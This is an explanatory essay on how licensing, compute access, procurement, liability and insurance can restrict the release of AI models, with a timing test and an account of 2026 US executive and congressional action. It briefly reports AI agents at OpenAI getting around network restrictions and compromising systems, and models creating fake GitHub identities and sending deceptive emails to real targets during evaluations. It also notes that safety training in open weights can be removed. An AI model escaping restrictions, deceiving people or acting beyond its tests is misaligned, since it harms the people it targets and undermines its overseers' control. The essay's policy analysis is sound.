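# Procurement, insurance, licensing, liability and compute access as means of restricting AI release

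## What release means, who can stop it and what acting in time requires

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers usually decide for themselves when to release a new model and to whom. Other parties can constrain that decision. A government can require permission before release, a public buyer can refuse to deal with the developer, an insurer can decline to cover it, a court can order it to pay damages, and a supplier of computing power can cut off its access. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to force offline two models that the American developer Anthropic had already released, which went further than most observers had seen a government go.

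Whether such a power prevents harm depends a good deal on timing. A dangerous capability can do damage within days of appearing, and another developer may soon offer the same capability from a place where the power does not apply.

### Models, weights, compute and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means one model can write text, produce software and operate a computer, whereas older systems each did a single job. Building a frontier model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

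Such a model contains a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. After training, the weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model. The first and heaviest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Answering a single request with the finished model takes far less compute, though the total across millions of users is large.

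Safeguards are measures that developers take against harmful use. Some are in the weights, as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests. Others are filters that block dangerous questions or answers, checks on who the customer is, and staff who watch for abuse. The developer applies these to the model on its own servers, so a person who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

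### From internal use to open weights

Release is a matter of degree. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, from fully closed through staged, hosted, cloud and downloadable to fully open. Four stages cover most of what matters to the question of who can stop a release: internal use, partner access, public hosted access and open weights.

In internal use, only the developer's own staff and software run the model. The developer has released nothing and can switch the model off, but harm can still occur. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July 2026, AI agents (models set up to carry out long tasks with little supervision) got around network restrictions during internal training and cybersecurity tests at OpenAI. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and of those of Hugging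 Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. A power that applies only at release would not have prevented this. Outside authorities often do not know what developers are running internally, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists secure infrastructure for notifying them when internal deployments cross regulatory thresholds as a priority.

Partner access lets selected outsiders, often security firms or researchers, use the model under agreed conditions. With public hosted access, anyone who signs up can use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. At both stages, the model normally stays on servers the developer controls.

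Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explained why that arrangement preserves control. A model is a piece of information, which people can copy and alter, but it is also a tool, which people can use without holding a copy. A developer that provides only the use of the tool can decide who logs in and for what purpose, monitor what they do, close the accounts of those who break the rules, and later remove a capability that proves unsafe. It loses these powers if it hands over the information. Shevlane gave the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried that its output was often offensive. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model without that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of it, so partial disclosure did not separate good uses from bad ones.

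A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe this step as one-directional: a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can then close it again. The developer can no longer restrict access, monitor use or roll back the release. The safety training inside the weights remains, but users can often remove it with a little further training. By retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples, researchers have broken some of the best methods for making them "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data lasts better, because users cannot reactivate what the model never learned, but they can still supply the missing information later.

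Open weights also have benefits that any restriction would sacrifice. Tse and colleagues list independent scrutiny, safety research that requires direct access to a model's internals, on-site use where sensitive data cannot leave, and the ability of defenders to adapt a model to protect their own networks. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, jointly produced the framework. Z.ai has a commercial interest in openness, which if anything makes the writers' frankness about irreversibility more persuasive.

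Z.ai's GLM-5.3 went through the stages in order. In August 2026 the company warned that the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai gave access first to selected security partners and then to more users through an API. It then released the weights, which anyone can now download from the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face. Z.ai could have withdrawn the model at any point before it released the weights.

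Access can therefore be revoked at the first three stages but not at the fourth, with some qualifications. After a hosted model is withdrawn, users still have what they obtained from it, such as a working method of attack. Other developers can also train a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this can speed the spread of advanced capabilities even when the stronger model is closed. Partner access is harder to revoke if the partner receives a copy of the weights instead of a login, because the developer has to trust that the copy goes no further.

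### Five levers and who holds them

The choices that Solaiman and Shevlane described belong to the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points this out and proposes that regulators administer the tiers of access instead. A lever is a power, held by someone other than the developer, to stop, delay or narrow the release of an AI system. Z.ai's two-week delay was voluntary, so it did not involve a lever. An outside evaluator also lacks a lever if it may inspect a model and publish a warning but cannot stop, delay or narrow the release.

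There are five levers to consider:

- Licensing makes release unlawful until an authority has given permission. The authority can refuse, or can attach conditions such as further testing or a narrower group of users.
- Compute access is the power to withhold the chips or cloud services that a developer needs to train a model or serve it to customers. Chip makers and cloud companies hold it directly, and governments hold it through export controls and other orders to those companies.
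- Procurement is the power of public bodies to choose what they buy. They can write safety conditions into a contract, or exclude a supplier altogether.
- Liability is the power of courts to make a developer pay for harm that its system has caused. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it.
- Insurance passes part of a developer's possible losses to an insurer in return for a premium. The insurer can demand precautions, exclude certain risks from the policy or refuse cover.

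Procurement, insurance, licensing, liability and compute access differ in who controls them, what triggers them, and whether they forbid a release or only make it more expensive.

| Lever | Main holder | Typical trigger | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | State | An application or a test result | Forbids it until permission comes |
| Compute access | Supplier, sometimes under state orders | A contract term, an export rule or an incident | Raises its cost; can block it if no other supplier exists |
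| Procurement | Public buyer | A contract negotiation or a security finding | Raises its cost through lost sales |
| Liability | Court | A lawsuit, usually after an injury | Raises its cost; an injunction can forbid it |
| Insurance | Insurer | An application, a renewal or an incident | Raises its cost; can block it if the law requires cover |

The last column's distinction between forbidding and charging is less firm than it looks. If a large company can easily afford the fine for breaking a prohibition, the prohibition works as a charge. A developer that earns most of its revenue from government contracts may treat losing them as a prohibition. The effect depends on the developer's alternatives as much as on the lever's legal form.

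Technology law generally draws a related distinction, between preventing harm and responding to it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) places licensing and testing before release on the preventive side. Prevention is more valuable when harm is hard to reverse, but it requires regulators to predict the harm, and they may restrict too much when a technology has so many uses. Response lets society learn from what went wrong, but only after people have been harmed. Curl and Rozenshtein add that when harm happens fast, as in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, remedies after the event may come too late to help.

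No one controls the whole path from chips to users. Rosenbacke and colleagues use "polycentric", a term from governance theory, for an arrangement in which several partly independent centres, "each with its own lever", watch one another. Each centre in effect holds a partial veto. A pension fund can refuse to invest and a hospital can refuse to buy without each other's agreement, but the developer may find another investor or customer.

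It is debatable whether partial vetoes add up to control. They do not depend on one authority being competent, informed and willing to act, and a developer that loses its insurance, cloud contract and public customers together is in serious difficulty. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that funds, insurers, cloud providers and customers deal only with developers that accept independent supervision. But each veto holder may wait for another to act, and each has only part of the relevant information. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that contracts will bind only willing developers, since others can withdraw or move to another jurisdiction, and that durable oversight will need statutes. Their paper offers a design and some historical parallels but tests neither on AI developers, and three of its four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

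### The timing test

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as a capacity to intervene "while intervention can still alter the outcome". For restrictions on release, that condition can be expressed as simple arithmetic.

Suppose that outsiders first gain access to a dangerous capability on day 0. Three intervals must pass before a lever has any effect. Someone has to detect the capability, the holder of the lever has to decide what to do, and the decision has to take effect. Meanwhile two deadlines approach. One is the day on which the capability causes serious harm. The other is the day on which an equivalent becomes available from a source that the lever does not reach, such as an open-weight model from another country. The lever acts in time if

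*days to detect + days to decide + days to take effect < days until serious harm or an equivalent elsewhere, whichever comes first.*

The difference between the two sides is the number of days of protection.

In a hypothetical case, a developer opens a hosted model to the public, and on day 10 testers discover that it can break into well-defended company networks. A government decides on day 40 to suspend access, and the developer complies on day 45, before any serious attack has occurred. On day 150 a different developer publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Discovery took 10 days, the decision another 30 and compliance another 5, so the suspension provided 150 − 45 = 105 days of protection. The 150-day figure is arbitrary, though open-weight models did trail the frontier by months in 2026.

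Suppose no government acts and a victim sues. The court rules after three years, or about 1,095 days. By then the open-weight equivalent has been available for 945 days, so an order against the first developer protects nobody from the capability. The ruling may still compensate the victim.

Changing the inputs shows where a lever can fail. If detection takes 60 days instead of 10, the suspension takes effect on day 95 and protection falls to 55 days. Slow detection is a realistic worry. In the OpenAI incident, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. The engineers had full access to the systems concerned, and an outside authority would not. If the attack comes on day 30, the suspension fails the test for that attack, although it may prevent a second one. If the developer publishes its own weights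 on day 24, two weeks after the discovery, there is nothing left to suspend by the time of a decision on day 40.

If a lever operates before release, the intervals run while the model is still in internal use, so detection and decision happen before outsiders are exposed. This is the main attraction of licensing. The second deadline still applies, because a regulator that holds back one developer's model does not hold back anyone else's.

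It can be hard to judge whether an open-weight model is equivalent. Tse and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge such a model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it through further training, not by how it behaves when published. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests may therefore count as equivalent before it appears to be. However, the largest open-weight models need substantial hardware and expertise to run and modify, so a capability available to a professional team is not immediately available to everyone. This can change abruptly, because one skilled group can remove the safeguards and republish the modified model.

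The same consideration affects how much a restriction achieves. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If an open model only reproduces abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, withholding it achieves little. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning for a single release but note that, over a series, each release can look harmless compared with the one before it while the total risk keeps rising.

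The 105 days of protection help only to the extent that people use them, for instance to repair the flaws that the model can find. A lever that passes the timing test creates a delay, and its value depends on whether defences improve faster during that delay than the capability spreads.

### Effects before a lever is used

The lawsuit in the invented case came too late to provide protection, but it would have been more useful if the developer had expected it. A company that expects to pay for the damage its model causes may test the model for longer, add safeguards or limit access to a few vetted partners before anyone is harmed. The anticipatory effect is this kind of change in a developer's conduct before release, caused by the prospect of a lever being used later.

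Curl and Rozenshtein argue that tort liability, which lets injured people claim compensation, also helps prevent harm, because the threat of later sanctions gives companies a reason to take care now. Under the timing test, this means that protection doesn't have to wait for a court's decision. If fear of a lawsuit leads the developer to limit its model to vetted partners for 60 days, the public is protected from day 0, three years before the court would have ruled.

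As with liability, a developer may change its plans because it expects to lose a public contract, an insurance policy or a licence, but the threat has to be believable. Research on deterrence finds that the certainty of punishment influences conduct far more than its severity does, which led Curl and Rozenshtein to suggest that governments might gain more from investing in detection than from raising penalties. A power that its holder never uses may lose its influence. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which had expressed concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

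Fear of consequences can also encourage unhelpful behavior. Surgeons whose death rates are published have an incentive to turn away the sickest patients. A developer might likewise avoid running a test whose result could later appear in court, or rush a release before a new rule takes effect.

The anticipatory effect is hard to measure because nobody observes the release that would have happened without the threat, and developers have several reasons for holding back. Shevlane describes how OpenAI offered GPT-3, an early language model, only through a controlled interface. OpenAI was concerned about misuse, such as the mass production of disinformation, but it also had commercial motives for keeping the model on its own servers. A developer's restraint is therefore weak evidence that a lever caused it.

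### Collingridge's dilemma of control

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty of acting in time to control a technology, which he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, society can control it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). People have by then built their businesses and habits around the technology, and those who profit from it resist change.

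Both halves of the dilemma add delay in the timing test. Ignorance lengthens the time it takes to detect a danger and decide on a response. Entrenchment lengthens the time it takes for a decision to have effect, because customers depend on the model that a government wants to suspend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed.

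Open weights make the second half of the dilemma much worse. Collingridge was thinking of technologies such as nuclear power, which become entrenched over years or decades as capital and interests accumulate. Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control in a day, even if no one depends on the model yet.

Societies have controlled some technologies, so the dilemma does not hold if taken literally. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the tension is real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. Its leading examples are civil aviation and nuclear power, complicated systems with a small chance of disaster that industrial societies have nonetheless managed well. Engineers built in several layers of protection, so one failure rarely led to catastrophe. The danger was also concentrated in a limited number of facilities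 or standardised designs, controlled by technically competent organisations, which made it possible to monitor them and spread the lessons of small failures.

How far this reassurance extends to AI depends on the stage of release. Hosted frontier models share some of the favourable conditions because a few companies run them in identifiable data centres and can change them centrally, but open-weight models share almost none. The article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the sources of risk that societies have found hardest to manage, and this description fits general-purpose AI well. It also observes that regulation often lags and then catches up, as when countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before cleaning them up, and that this pattern counts as success only if no sudden or irreversible damage occurs in the meantime.

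Collingridge proposed several ways to keep technology under control despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling emphasise these remedies, which later writers have tended to neglect in favour of the dilemma itself. Collingridge argued that decision-makers should favour technologies whose errors they can discover and correct, a quality he called corrigibility. They should also keep other options open, avoid dependence on a single technology and manage entrenchment early. These remedies do not require an accurate forecast of what a technology will do.

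For AI, this advice favours releasing a model to partners first, then through hosted access, and finally as open weights, with enough time at each stage for problems to surface. The time needed depends on how quickly others can detect a problem and act on it. Z.ai's two weeks with GLM-5.3 would have covered the 10 days testers needed in the invented case above, but not the 30 days the government then took to decide.

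## Licensing: permission before release

Licensing means requiring permission before release, as most countries already do for new medicines and passenger aircraft. In debates about AI, people also use the word for weaker arrangements, in which a developer must disclose some information to the government or the public but does not need permission to release its model.

Registration requires a developer to identify itself to an authority, and notification requires it to report a particular model or incident. Transparency duties require it to publish documents, typically a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and a model card describing each model's abilities and limits. California, New York and Illinois have enacted transparency laws for frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. Such laws can require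 very little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's law by publishing a bare framework that describes its precautions in general terms.

A government learns more about AI models from voluntary testing but gains no additional power over their release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models before release with their developers' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

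Licensing is the only one of these arrangements under which a model stays unreleased if the authority does nothing. Some proposals mix licensing with the other approaches. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework that resembles licensing in that CAISI must test models before release. However, CAISI cannot block them, and a developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline.

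### The case for licensing

OpenAI openly favoured licensing powerful models in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, before American politics turned against regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in June 2026. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed, and proposed required technical testing modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

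The argument for licensing assumes that testers can recognise a danger before release, that an authority can judge it competently, and that the authority can enforce a refusal. If all three assumptions hold, the public is never exposed to the danger.

### Recognising danger before release

Some dangers do show up early. Anthropic described its Mythos model's exceptional hacking ability when it announced the model in April 2026, about two months before the government acted against it. Hacking ability is well suited to testing because a model either breaks into a practice network or fails to.

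Safeguards are harder to judge in advance, because a small team of testers has a few weeks to look for a way around a filter, while thousands of people can look for as long as they like after release. The government's June order against Anthropic came after someone reported a vulnerability in Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos. Bullock observes that the problem apparently surprised officials.

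Models also do things that nobody thought to test for. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during cybersecurity evaluations. The models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, but its researchers still could not fully explain why the models had turned from the test environment to real targets. Testing exposed this behaviour, which supports the case for licensing, but a fixed list of test questions might well have missed it.

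Tests are generally better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one, because an ability that doesn't appear in a test may appear with a better prompt or better tools. When a test finds no dangerous ability, a licence turns that weaker evidence into official approval, which customers may trust more than they should.

### Judging danger competently

Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and most of them work for the companies that build these models. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that compulsory evaluations constrain developers only as far as the evaluator is able to carry them out, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. Bullock accepts that the government lacks this capacity but, contrary to most sceptics, concludes that Congress should start building it before a crisis makes strict regulation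 necessary, because an agency cannot acquire technical competence in a few months.

An authority also needs a standard to apply. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would treat a developer's precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). No laboratory test can settle whether precautions meet that standard, because someone would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of an attack with mass casualties, and competent officials could disagree.

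Such broad discretion makes political use more likely. The James Madison Institute objects that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for later administrations. "Inevitably" seems too strong, since regulators of aircraft and medicines have held comparable powers for decades under published standards and court supervision. The objection is much stronger where the standards are secret and the developer cannot appeal.

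### Enforcing a refusal

A government can fairly easily enforce a licence refusal against a domestic company that hosts a model in its own data centres, but it has little power over a foreign developer that publishes weights abroad. With a domestic open-weight model, enforcement works only before publication, which gives licensing an advantage over measures that take effect later.

In the United States, the government also needs legal authority to require licenses. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to regulate a matter of great economic or political importance, and licensing frontier models would very probably count as one. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, the president could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without authority from an existing or new statute, and courts would quickly block an attempt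 to do so.

Even with a statute, licensing has to satisfy the First Amendment. A rule that forbids publication without permission is a prior restraint, which courts treat with particular suspicion. How far the amendment protects AI models is unsettled. On one reading of the case law, it probably covers a model's algorithms and the text that people create with the model, but not its weights. If so, a ban on publishing weights would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing the code and ideas behind them.

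Even a licensing scheme that affects speech can be constitutional if its procedures are fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt court decision. A licensing law with short deadlines and court review would therefore be easier to defend in court than informal pressure that offers neither.

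### Executive Order 14409 step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark, which is a set of tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and choose a threshold.
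2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines which models cross the threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models". A developer can ask about a model that is still under development.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners that will have early access.
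5. A final clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

The 30 days come before partners get access, so the public might wait considerably longer. The commentary *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. It calls the cut a very small concession and describes the order as a step toward licensing.

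On paper, however, the order describes voluntary testing. It gives the government no power to refuse a release and sets no penalty for a developer that declines. If developers do take part, the process has advantages under the timing test, because government testers can find a dangerous cyber capability while the model is still in internal use, and defenders with early access can use the delay. The order also lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should receive better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

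The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several ways the process could miss a danger. Major developers might decline to participate, the criteria might cover too few models, or 30 days might be too short to find the problem. The service, which advises Congress, also noted that the order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear what resources the technical work will have. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

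### How voluntary review came to resemble licensing

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners rather than to the public. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

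The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements, along with an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The limited preview therefore lasted 13 days. On 21 July Google said that it, too, had given the government a model before release, a cybersecurity version of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

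Accounts differ on how far the government controlled the list of early users. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. OpenAI's account implies much less government control, though the order's fourth step makes some joint selection likely.

Critics at think tanks with very different politics have called this licensing in practice. On the day of OpenAI's limited launch, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in August. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Fortune that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors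 de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything from the Biden years.

The administration's formal position, stated in the order's final clause, is that the programme creates no licence. This is legally correct, since OpenAI received a request and no statute made it a crime to refuse. But a request is harder to refuse when the government has just taken a competitor's models off the market. The Center for American Progress says it is "certain" that OpenAI noticed what had happened to Anthropic. That is an inference about motive, and OpenAI could also have had its own reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Still, this is better evidence of an anticipatory effect than most cases of restraint offer, because OpenAI itself named the government as the cause and said it had planned otherwise.

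An informal licence is in some ways worse for a developer than a formal one. A licensing statute normally sets a deadline for the decision, requires reasons for a refusal and lets a court review them. OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal, and the order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. The Center for American Progress says a president with such discretion could, for example, give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back one company's model while a favoured competitor releases its own. It does not allege that either has happened. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and asks Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possible reversal by Congress.

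Stratfor objects that limits on release threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A delay of 13 days seems unlikely to do that by itself. Uncertainty may be the larger problem, since a company that does not know whether its next launch will be delayed by two weeks or six months will struggle to promise its customers anything.

### The unpublished framework

Officials met the order's 1 August deadline for finishing the framework. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but did not describe the framework's contents. On 4 August the White House discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The administration did not plan to publish it, so public knowledge of it comes from people familiar with that meeting.

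According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. Various officials conduct the review, and no single agency is in charge. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it. The developer's employees also have limited access. Nolan points out that this would restrict internal use, which many earlier proposals ignored.

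Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Late submission lets the government test nearly the same product the public will use, but it leaves internal use before submission unexamined. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions during that period, in training and testing. A late review also puts pressure on the reviewers, because the developer may already have a launch date and customers waiting.

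Keeping the White House AI framework secret gives large companies an advantage, because developers that have read it can plan their tests and launch dates around it while others must guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that smaller and open-source companies were largely absent from the August previews. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had asked the White House to publish the framework.

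There is a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark itself classified. Published questions would let a developer train a model to hide its abilities on them, and could point attackers to the most useful questions. This argument does not apply to the rest of the framework, because a government can say who must apply, how long a review lasts and how to challenge the result without revealing any test questions.

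The exemption for open models is harder to assess. Axios reports that the framework excludes them and that, under its terms, nothing in it should restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption the next day. Some observers told Nolan that it could help smaller companies catch up because they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American framework would have had little influence on their developers anyway.

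The exemption is odd from a safety standpoint. The framework requests a review of closed models, which a company can still withdraw after release, but not of open-weight models, for which a review before release is the last chance to act. The best defence of the exemption is that the most capable American models are closed, and that it preserves the benefits of openness while open models are less capable, though this defence weakens as open models catch up.

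*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two sources are not independent, but CBS News had reported the same in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

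### Release powers in the European Union and China

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company does not need permission to release a general-purpose model. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks if the model meets the Act's criteria for "systemic risk", and it must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and, under Article 93, ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that fails to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the companies' duties applied from August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers from August 2026.

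The European power will usually operate after release, so the public will be using the model during the days it takes to detect a problem and decide what to do. The power has a clearer legal basis than the American arrangement and a wider reach, since systemic risk includes more than cyberattacks. But a recall works fully only for hosted models. With open weights, the Commission can only order a company to stop offering the download.

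China's system is closer to licensing. Rules in force since August 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, and require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for those that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China oversees the process, and in practice companies wait for the agency to accept their filing before they open a chatbot to the public. Much of the assessment concerns politically sensitive or unlawful content. The system shows that a government can run prior approval for many models at once, but it is much weaker evidence that prior approval can identify dangerous technical capabilities or keep a model's weights from spreading abroad.

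### Proposals before Congress

In the United States, lawmakers moved from transparency towards licensing within about six months. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan negotiated in the spring of 2026, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent auditors. It would also give CAISI $100 million a year and the authority to write detailed rules. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed passing it as written, partly because it did not clearly require developers to fix the faults auditors found and partly because it would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly argues that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

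Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and impose heavier duties on larger companies. Companies in the top tier would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which would report at least every six months. The penalties in this part of the bill are mainly for breaching procedural duties, such as hiring the verifier, giving it access and replying to its reports (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

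The bill's stronger power is an emergency order. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion over a year, which few companies could treat as an ordinary business expense. Wilful violations would be crimes. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds, so the bill would also limit the improvised methods used in June.

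A developer could still release a model without asking permission, so this is not licensing, but it can be fast. In the invented case from the previous section, testers discovered a dangerous capability on day 10, the government's suspension took effect on day 45, and an open-weight equivalent appeared on day 150. Under the July bill, a verifier that made the same discovery would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, by day 13. If the secretary issued a provisional order on day 14 and the developer complied at once, the order would run until day 59. A final order could then run until day 149. The public would have 135 days of protection instead of 105.

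The calculation depends on a willing and well-informed secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, notes that the secretary doesn't have to act on a referral and that only about five companies are large enough to need a verifier. The bill grants no power to demand documents and provides no money for the new office that would run the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes the same complaint. This matters for the timing test because an office without investigators may never learn what happened on day 10.

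Other bills would give the power to someone else or broaden it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous system and would require developers to be able to shut their models down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would create a power to block unsafe models, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws.

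Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act brought full licensing to Congress in December. It would require approval before an advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues write that the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They consider it one of the three serious bills under discussion, along with a revised FRONTIER Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Six months earlier, Obernolte had accepted federal oversight only in exchange for overriding state laws.

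Amodei went further in November with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. It also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training and the waiting period would apply before a finished model exists or while it is in internal use, so they could reach dangers that a licence for release would miss, but they would be harder to check from outside. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some suspicion is natural when a leading company proposes rules that it can afford more easily than its smaller competitors. The tiers in the FRONTIER Act are one answer to this concern, because they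 would place the heaviest duties on companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

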